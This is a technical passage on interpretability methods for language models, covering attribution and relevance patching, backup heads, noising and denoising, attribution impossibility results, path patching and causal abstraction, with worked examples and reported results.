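Averaging also allows a wider choice of output measures. Researchers often use the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient on the original prompt is zero. As Syed and colleagues point out, attribution patching then gives every component a score of zero. On the blended prompts, the gradient is not zero, so the method works.

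### Relevance patching

Relevance patching keeps the formula of attribution patching but takes its multiplier from a modified backward pass, using the propagation rules described earlier:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ρ

Here ρ is the coefficient that layer-wise relevance propagation produces in place of the gradient. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

A gradient is exact only for very small patches, so changing a correct gradient can improve its prediction for a larger one. In the earlier example of SiLU at an input of 2, the slope is 1.09 and the frozen sigmoid factor is 0.88.

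| Input after the patch | True change in output | Using the gradient | Using the frozen factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
| −1 | −2.03 | −3.27 | −2.64 |

The gradient better predicts the patch to 3, where the function is nearly straight. The frozen factor is exact for the patch to zero and more accurate than the gradient for the patch to −1. Relevance patching therefore relies on its rules approximating the average slope of typical patches, which they are not guaranteed to do for a particular patch.

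Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts, with the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. They compared the estimates with the effects of exact patches to the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. Each table entry gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for relevance patching.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
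|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

The largest gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, the correlation changed by less than 0.04 in six of the eight models tested, and in GPT-2 small it fell slightly. Attribution patching was already accurate for attention in most of these models, so there was little to improve. The experiments also used no special rule for attention, although the paper includes freezing the attention weights among its rules for transformers.

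Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, improved on all three measures but only reached correlations between 0.549 and 0.622, so the nearly perfect results for GPT-2 may not carry over to larger models. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant error in scale, so a value of 0.956 doesn't mean the estimated effects had the right size. A few very bad estimates can also greatly lower a correlation. In GPT-2, one of the clearest differences between the methods was in the first MLP, which acts almost as part of the token embedding and where attribution patching gives poor estimates.

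In a second test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used relevance patching to find circuits of learned features for verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found by Integrated Gradients with ten steps, and finding them took a fraction of the computation.

### Screening first, then patching

For most purposes, the estimates don't have to be exact. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all components by estimated effect and then patching the top ones, which exposes any that scored too high. In their tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than any other approach they tried, except their own improved version of it. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

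Patching only the highest-scoring components will miss any important component that scored too low. To check for such misses, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component they missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of components roughly add up when several are patched together.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also uses the real patches to correct estimates for unpatched components, on the same prompt or on others. Its method learns from the patches how the estimates tend to go wrong.

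## What is missed when parts back each other up or work only together?

Patching one component measures exactly what happens when that component changes, but only while all the others stay in place. If a second component can do the same work, removing the first changes little. If two components work only as a pair, each gets credit for the whole result. Gradients have both problems too. A more accurate gradient estimate doesn't help, because the patch it estimates has the same problems.

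### Two heads and one output

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a tiny transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. Its activation function combines the two outputs, a and b, in one of two ways:

redundancy: f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)
joint action: f = ReLU(a + b − 1)

At a = b = 1, both functions give 1.

| | Redundancy | Joint action |
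|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each head | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when a alone is set to zero | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when b alone is set to zero | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when both are set to zero | 1 | 1 |

Removing both heads takes the output from 1 to 0 in both the redundant and joint cases, but adding up the heads' individual effects predicts the wrong drop in each. In the redundant case, the gradient correctly predicts that removing either head alone will change nothing, so the effects add up to 0, and an analyst relying on them would conclude that neither head matters. In the joint case, each head has an effect of 1, so the effects add up to 2. The only way to find the true drop is to remove both heads at once.

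### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Language models contain redundancy of this kind, such as the backup name mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these backups compensate. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When the team removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had made up for part of the loss.

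McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. On 1,209 prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time in their 7-billion-parameter model with that layer's output on 15 other prompts, and compared the direct contributions of all later layers before and after. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This model was trained without dropout, so its compensation must have another cause.

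Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda removed single heads, using a million tokens of ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. By a rough estimate, the change in the final normalisation divisor alone made up for 30% of a head's direct contribution.

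In a much smaller model, Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found components that seem dispensable one at a time but not together. Ye trained ten four-layer transformers to sort numbers and picked out components with large gradients but small ablation effects. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them jointly lowered it by 43.8 points, with a range of 10 to 73 between training runs. Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components. The joint result suggests instead that single ablations undervalue them. (Ye's gradients are with respect to the weights, not the activations, so this is only indirect evidence about activation-based scores.)

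### More support or less opposition?

A later component can compensate for an ablated one by raising the logit more or by lowering it less. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 70% of whatever the first adds. Removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the later one then has nothing to cancel. This looks like a 70% repair even though no backup has started working. McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of compensation. Attention layers accounted for more of it after early ablations, while after late ablations it came almost entirely from MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit.

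Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is a release of opposition that was already there. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct answer. The team moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to those on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured the effect of later components at each step.

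Most of the later components responded in proportion to the change in the core signal, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal fails would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those gave more support to the right verdict as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted two held-out intermediate steps, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The same test on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small gave a similar result for seven of the ten heads it could reach.

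This is good evidence for those 81 components, but the team chose them because they write words related to truth or falsehood, and the main experiment covered only one task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the net backup response grew, and the heads that suppress copied tokens gradually stopped suppressing them.

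Components also often oppose each other when nothing is removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The models learn this during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear by 21%. GPT-2 lacks the pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

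Attribution from a single ordinary run can detect a component that actively opposes another, for example through its negative direct contribution, but it may miss a backup component that is inactive in that run.

Even the term "backup" is sometimes doubtful. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested GPT-2's backup heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Other backup heads' effects did change when the name movers weren't working. One head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another head went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

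### Noising and denoising

Patching between two prompts can go in either direction. Noising puts activations from the counterfactual prompt, often called the corrupted prompt, into a run on the original prompt. Denoising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

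They compare joint action to an AND gate and redundancy to an OR gate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues add the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. In their toy model, the ADDER's two heads output 1 and 1.5. Suppose the corrupted prompt sets both heads to zero:

| Gate | Noising one head | Denoising one head | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Noising |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | Denoising |
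| ADDER | 2.5 → 1.5 or 1 | 0 → 1 or 1.5 | Both |

Gradients follow the same pattern. At a = b = 0, the OR function has a slope of 1 for each head and the AND function has a slope of 0, so a backward pass on the corrupted run detects the redundancy that a backward pass on the original run misses.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the difference between the two directions:

noising drop − denoising gain = δ_cᵀ H δ_rest

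Here δ_c is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_rest is the change in everything that reaches later layers by other routes, and H is the Hessian, averaged over the region between the two runs. The difference is −1 for each head in the OR gate and +1 for each head in the AND gate. It is zero if the later layers are linear in that region, and small if the prompts are similar.

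In GPT-2 small, the choice between denoising and noising changes which heads look important. When the corrupted indirect object prompts used three different names, denoising one name mover head raised the logit difference by 2.58, the most of any head, but noising it lowered the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect. The nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads all ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them did under denoising. These heads signal that a name has been repeated, and restoring just one has little effect while the rest of the network is processing a sentence with no repetition. When the corrupted prompts only swapped the names, the two rankings nearly agreed, with a correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.51 for three different names.

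### Why circuit discovery misses OR gates

Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues work out how each type handles an OR gate. Gradient-based methods score every connection while the others are intact, so both branches score near zero. If a greedy search tries removing branch a first, the output doesn't change, so the search leaves a out. Removing b then makes the output collapse, so the search keeps b. If it had started with b, it would have kept a instead. Methods that learn a mask over all connections also tend to keep only one branch, and which one depends on the mask's starting values.

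Researchers also have an incentive to leave out a second branch, because they usually want a small circuit that reproduces the model's output, and the extra branch makes the circuit larger without making it more accurate. But if they delete the circuit from the model, the branch they left out keeps the behaviour going. Chen, Zhu and colleagues call a circuit complete if deleting it destroys the behaviour, which is a different property from having contributions that add up to the output.

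Their solution is to search with both noising and denoising. They classify connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. This at most doubles the computation. They tried it with three search methods on three tasks in GPT-2 small, for circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Deleting the combined circuits did more damage than deleting noising circuits of the same size, and the combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well. The improvement was largest for the gradient method, which otherwise finds no OR connections. The results also depended less on the random seed.

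Ablating pairs of connections gives some support for the labels. These are examples from indirect object identification, with the effect on the output measured as a KL divergence:

| Gate | Both connections kept | One kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as we would expect of backups, and the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions.

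The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it will include ADDER connections that the other search left out, and these will look like AND gates. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits the same size. They also acknowledge other kinds of gate, such as exclusive or. A majority gate, whose output needs any two of three parts, would also cause trouble, because testing one part at a time misses all three. Removing one part changes nothing, and neither does restoring one part when all three are off.

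### The cost of testing combinations

An analyst would have to test every subset of components to be sure of finding every dependence. A set of n components has 2^n subsets, which is about a million for 20 components and about 2 × 10^43 for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

The obvious economy is to test only pairs. If D is the drop in output when a set of components is removed, the interaction between a and b is

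I(a, b) = D(a, b) − D(a) − D(b)

The pairwise interaction is +1 in the redundant case and −1 in the joint case. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, and Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776. But testing pairs can miss redundancy among three parts. If each of the three can do the job alone, as in f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), removing any one or two of them has no effect, so every individual drop and every pairwise interaction is zero.

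Larger groups can interact strongly in real models too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in GPT-2's indirect object circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 when its outputs are replaced.

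Second derivatives can estimate pairwise interactions with less compute. One backward pass through the gradient, as in the second-order correction for one component, estimates a component's interactions with all the others. However, both toy functions are flat or straight around a = b = 1, so their second derivatives there are zero and this method finds no interaction in either.

Another compromise is the Shapley value, the same average over switching-on orders as in the Shapley–Shubik method. In practice, researchers sample some of the orders, and each order takes about one run per component. In the redundant case, the first head switched on adds 1 and the second adds nothing, while in the joint case the second adds 1 and the first nothing. Each head therefore averages one half in both cases. The shares add up to the output, but researchers can't tell from them whether the heads back each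 other up or work only together. Integrated Gradients from zero also gives each head one half in both cases. Shapley values average over states in which most of the network is off, so they don't measure the effect of removing a component from the working model.

Sampling random subsets rarely removes the right combination. If each sample removes a random tenth of the components, it removes both members of a given pair only about 1% of the time, and all members of a given trio about 0.1% of the time.

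Gong and colleagues instead ask only which components become more important once a particular set is removed. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate's ablation effect before and after removing that set, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. They prove that the change in the effect equals the sum of all interactions, of any order, between the candidate and the removed set. The method needs only two runs per candidate, plus two shared runs, because it doesn't separate the individual interactions.

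They also prove that scores from the intact model cannot detect some backups. Suppose we add to the redundant case a third head, c, that also outputs 1 but has no influence on anything. Heads b and c then have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so no score based on those three numbers can distinguish them. But if we first remove head a, removing b lowers the output by 1, while removing c still has no effect.

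On GPT-2 small, the team tested how well different scores separate the eight backup name movers from the other heads:

| Score | Area under the ROC curve (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching, intact model | 0.650 |
| EAP-IG, intact model | 0.581 |
| AtP* with gradient blocking, intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
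| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the AtP* estimate | 0.938 |

The last row shows that gradients work almost as well as exact ablations here, provided the analyst computes the gradients both before and after removing the name movers. The gain comes from comparing the two states, and it depends on removing the right heads. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, gave an average of only 0.40.

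An analyst therefore has to know the main components before looking for their backups. The evidence from other circuits is also weaker. Gong and colleagues tested twelve cases involving four types of head. They compared each head's growth score with its share of the repair, which they measured by holding the head at its original output. The correlation was positive in eleven cases but averaged only 0.12.

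## Which causal questions need an intervention?

An analyst can run the same prompt through a language model under any intervention, so the limits of a single run don't come from missing data. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that language models therefore avoid what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. In medicine, for example, nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on a different drug. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, add that researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather or an economy.

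A computer can always calculate the result of any intervention from the weights, but this requires evaluating the network in a state it was never in during the original run. One forward and one backward pass give the activations and gradients at a single point, and networks that behave differently elsewhere can have the same activations and gradients at that point.

### Networks with the same record

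In the earlier example network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − 3·x2) and y = 2·h1 + h2. A second network is identical except that h2 does not feed the output, so y = 2·h1.

| | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = (2, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient for the two inputs | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Activation times gradient for h1 and h2 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Output after setting x2 to zero | 6 | 4 |

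When x1 is 2, h2 is off for any x2 above 2/3, and the two networks compute the same function in that range. They differ only when x2 is below 2/3, and the original run did not use a value that low.

In the backward pass, the gradient with respect to h2 is 1 in the original and 0 in the twin, but the usual score loses this difference because it multiplies the gradient by h2's activation, which is zero. A third network keeps h2 connected but computes it as ReLU(−x2). At (2, 1), the input to that ReLU is −1, as in the original, and every other activation and every gradient also match. This means no rule that uses only the activations and gradients from this run can distinguish the third network from the original, even though setting x2 to zero still gives 4 in the third network and 6 in the original.

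An analyst who reads the weights can distinguish x1 − 3·x2 from −x2 and work out that only the first turns positive when x2 is set to zero. But this amounts to doing the intervention by hand. With billions of weights, the practical way to intervene is to run the model with the change made.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose a user wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its actual value while the others stay fixed. The user sees only the attributions and chooses between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user can apply any decision rule, including a randomized one.

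Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly rejects it, in the worst case over all models for which the second is true. The theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a fair coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, so in the worst case the attributions are no better than guessing.

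The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is defined as before, with the baseline output averaged if there are several baseline inputs. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

There are also two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the range of changes the user asks about. A baseline of zero usually does. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that match either hypothesis near the input and are piecewise linear farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

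A case with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the feature has value 1 and its baseline is 0. Model A outputs the feature itself. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. The full proof extends this to any pair of behaviours by preserving each behaviour near the input and changing the function farther away until the attribution takes the required value.

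### How far the theorem reaches

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people about trained models. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained small networks, none of them language models, on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the direction of a feature's influence, or whether it had much influence at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on images.

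The theorem does not rule out gradients, which can distinguish a feature that matters from one that doesn't with a specificity and sensitivity of 1 when the changes are small enough. Complete and linear methods can fail even for these small changes, because their scores also depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline.

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the effect of moving everything to the baseline at once. Geiger and colleagues use this property to turn Integrated Gradients into an intervention. If the baseline for a layer is the layer's activations on another prompt, the attributions add up to the exact effect of patching in those activations. But Integrated Gradients needs many passes to compute that sum, while the patch needs one.

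Running the model repeatedly also works. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than its input, and a user wants to know whether shifting ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect such an influence more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. Their formula gives five runs for a single pixel. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together.

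### Do the backward rules for transformers fall under it?

Mostly they don't, because they lack one or both of the properties.

| Method | Complete? | Linear? | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient | No | Yes | No |
| Input times gradient | Not in transformers | Yes | No |
| Frozen attention and gates | Only without biases and from a baseline of zero | Not always | Not directly |
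| AttnLRP, Layer-wise Target Propagation | No, some credit is lost at softmax | Not always | No |

Linearity fails for the rules in the last two rows because they depend on how a network computes its output, while the theorem assumes that an attribution depends only on the function being computed. For example, a network could compute x1 + x2 as (x1 + 1)·(x2 + 1) − x1·x2 − 1. Suppose the gate is x2 + 1 in the first product and x1 in the second. At (2, 3), freezing the gates gives x1 a score of 8 and x2 a score of −6, whereas a linear method would give them 2 and 3.

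A method can fail even if the theorem doesn't cover it. Every rule in the table that works from a single run, including the default settings of Jantsch and colleagues, gives the same scores to the original example network and the third one, because it passes nothing back through a neuron that is off. But the theorem doesn't show that such scores are usually wrong. In GPT-2 small, relevance patching agreed closely with exact patches, although checking this required running the exact patches.

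### A named alternative

The simplest causal question is what the model would have done if something specific had been different. Vig and colleagues study gender stereotypes by changing one word in a prompt and measuring how a GPT-2 model's pronoun probabilities change. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The gradient at "nurse" doesn't reliably estimate this effect, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and replacing one word with another is not a small change.

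The size of the effect depends on the alternative used for comparison. Over 2,873 prompts about professions, the average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112, but it was only 7.5 when the researchers replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they".

The measured effect of an intervention on an internal component can depend on how its input is changed. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) reports that GPT-2 small continued prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-" with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the representation of the number in one attention head's input lowered the rate to 82.5%, while substituting a different number left it at 88.0%. One possible explanation is that the head registers that the word is a number, but not which number. Substituting another number would preserve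 that information, but noise could disrupt it.

### Direct effects and effects through a path

A change to the input can affect the output by several routes, and an analyst may want to know how much of the effect goes through each. A component that lies between the input and the output is called a mediator. Vig and colleagues borrow two definitions from Judea Pearl. The natural direct effect is how much the output changes when the input changes but the mediator keeps its original value. The natural indirect effect is how much the output changes when the input stays the same but the mediator is set to the value it would have had after the change. Activation patching measures an indirect effect.

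Take h2 as the mediator in the example network, and change x2 from 1 to 0:

| | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0 | −2 |
| Direct effect, with h2 held at 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Indirect effect, with only h2 changed | +2 | 0 |

In the original, two effects of equal size cancel, while the twin has only the direct effect. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the output is a linear function of h1 and h2, but this isn't true in general.

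For gender stereotypes, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect. Individual attention heads also interacted very little, since the sum of their separate indirect effects was within about 11% of the effect of changing them all together. The strong backup behaviour of GPT-2's name movers therefore doesn't occur in every task. Changing the attention weights of just 10 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all 144.

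Patching a head's output shows its effect through every later component at once. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to find their circuit, limits the change to one route. To measure how a sender head influences the queries of a receiver head, an analyst does the following:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual one, and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's counterfactual output, holding all other heads at their original outputs, and record the receiver's new query.
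3. Run the original prompt once more, change only that query, and let everything after the receiver respond.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to establish that the four S-inhibition heads act through the queries of the name movers. The 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box* notes that path patching, unlike other patching methods, shows how components affect one another.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the method to any set of paths. For a network with two layers and skip connections, they write out

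output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. The test replaces x with a counterfactual input on the paths that supposedly don't matter and leaves it unchanged on the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same. Vig and colleagues instead change the part they are interested in and look for an effect.

They applied it to a well-known account of induction heads, which help a model complete "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" with "athan". In the simplest account, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head then looks for a token whose mark matches the current one and copies it. The test used two induction heads in a small attention-only model and ordinary web text. A score of 0% means a hypothesis does no better than assuming these heads don't matter, and 100% means it reproduces the model's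 loss on every token.

| Paths that count as important | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Only those in the simplest account | 28.2% |
| Also routes for the same tokens through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also routes from the last few tokens, to match longer phrases | 55.2% |

The simplest account describes a real mechanism but leaves out most of what these heads do. Attention patterns suggested which paths to add to the account, but measuring how much each addition explained required patching.

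### Necessary, sufficient and complete

Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Both tests use a clean run, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted run, which doesn't. For a whole circuit, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series on choosing between rival circuits, also applies both tests to everything outside the circuit.

| Property | Patch | The circuit passes if |
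|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean circuit into the corrupted run | The behaviour returns |
| Necessity | Corrupted circuit into the clean run | The behaviour disappears |
| Completeness | Clean surroundings into the corrupted run | The behaviour stays absent |
| Independence | Corrupted surroundings into the clean run | The behaviour remains |

In a toy network, several candidate circuits got perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one scored highest on the other two tests. Even these tests couldn't distinguish between versions of that circuit with the same components but different connections.

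Wang and colleagues use a stricter test of completeness. They remove the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model, and check that the two still perform alike. The differences were small when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets that produced a difference of up to 3.09, compared with the model's normal logit difference of 3.56. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers came closer to the full model's normal performance, falling short by 0.1 instead of 0.46, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

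### What information a part carries

To find out what a component represents, and not just whether it matters, an analyst can patch in activations from prompts that change one kind of information at a time. Wang and colleagues did this in the indirect object task to test whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the repeated name or its position. Patching in outputs from sentences with different position information lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs for a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mainly pass on where the name first appeared.

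Geiger and colleagues develop this idea into a general theory called causal abstraction. The analyst writes a simple algorithm that the network might be following and pairs each of the algorithm's variables with some part of the network. In an interchange intervention, the analyst runs the network on a base input but sets one of those parts to the value it takes on a source input. The analyst makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

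Their example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and compares the results.

| Run | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle; triangle, square | Yes | No | False |
| Source: square, triangle; triangle, triangle | No | Yes | False |
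| Base, with the first result from the source | No | No | True |

Both ordinary runs give "false", but the algorithm predicts "true" after the swap. If the network also switches to "true", this is good evidence that the swapped neurons represent whether the first pair matches.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If the base and source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary accuracy, which many different algorithms could achieve. The number of base and source pairs is the square of the number of inputs, so the 81 inputs possible with three shapes give 6,561 pairs.

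Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, and it passed the swap test. In a trained network, the algorithm was not visible in the weights, but a search found a rotation of the hidden activations under which it fit. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses the same kind of swap on a language model, Alpaca. The search itself relies on interventions, and because a flexible enough search might find a fit by chance, its result needs to be tested on new swaps.

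### Letters and contents in multiple-choice questions

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to choose an option and then output its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) investigates when each step happens in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The researchers first used linear probes, which only read recorded activations. Right after the last option, a probe on the middle layers could already identify the winning option. When the researchers shuffled the letters, the probe at this point still tracked the position of the winning content, whereas just before the answer it tracked the letter.

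A probe shows that information is present at some point in the network, but not that the model uses it there. So the researchers also ran patches with two kinds of counterfactual prompt. Suppose the original options include "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and white is correct. Swapping the letters gives "(B) white" and "(A) grey". Swapping the contents gives "(A) grey" and "(B) white". The correct answer changes from A to B in both cases, but in the first it's because white has a new letter in the same position, and in the second it's because white has moved to the position labeled B.

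The researchers took the activations at the end of each of the two options in the original prompt and copied them into the counterfactual prompt, matching options either by content or by letter. They copied either the whole state or only its value along one direction, which a probe had learned to use to identify correct options. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the logit of A, and 0 means it had no effect.

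| What was copied, and to where | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, contents swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, same content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| One direction, same letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole state, same content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole state, same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Wong and colleagues take the first two rows as evidence that the direction is tied to the letter, but a simple mark for "this option is correct" would give much the same result. White is correct in every version of the prompt, so copying the mark from white in one version to white in another changes little. Copying it onto grey, the option labelled A, makes grey look correct, and the model answers A.

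The third row is more informative when the letters are swapped, because the content and its place in the list stay the same and the patch mainly changes the letter. The patch restored the original answer completely in Llama and mostly in Qwen, which suggests that the state at the end of an option also carries that option's letter.

The models differ in the last row. Wong and colleagues write that after the contents are swapped, the whole state transfers better by content than by letter. That is true of Llama (0.70 by content, 0.18 by letter) but not of Qwen (0.71 by content, 0.91 by letter).

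They also patched the directions that the probe used to identify the winner. This had almost no effect right after the last option, where the probe could already identify the winner, and a strong effect only at the opening bracket just before the answer. They conclude that the models first choose an option and later convert it into a letter. The patches support the second step better than the first, because they tested only the probe's directions, and the model may use other parts of the state right after the last option.

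### One circuit, many inputs

Testing whether a circuit works across a range of inputs requires new runs. One way to test a circuit is to use it to predict where the model will fail. GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects relies on detecting which name is repeated, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name too. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

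The circuit predicted the failure but doesn't fully explain it. In the new sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of the correct name. The original analysis doesn't cover this because the correct name appears only once in the original sentences.

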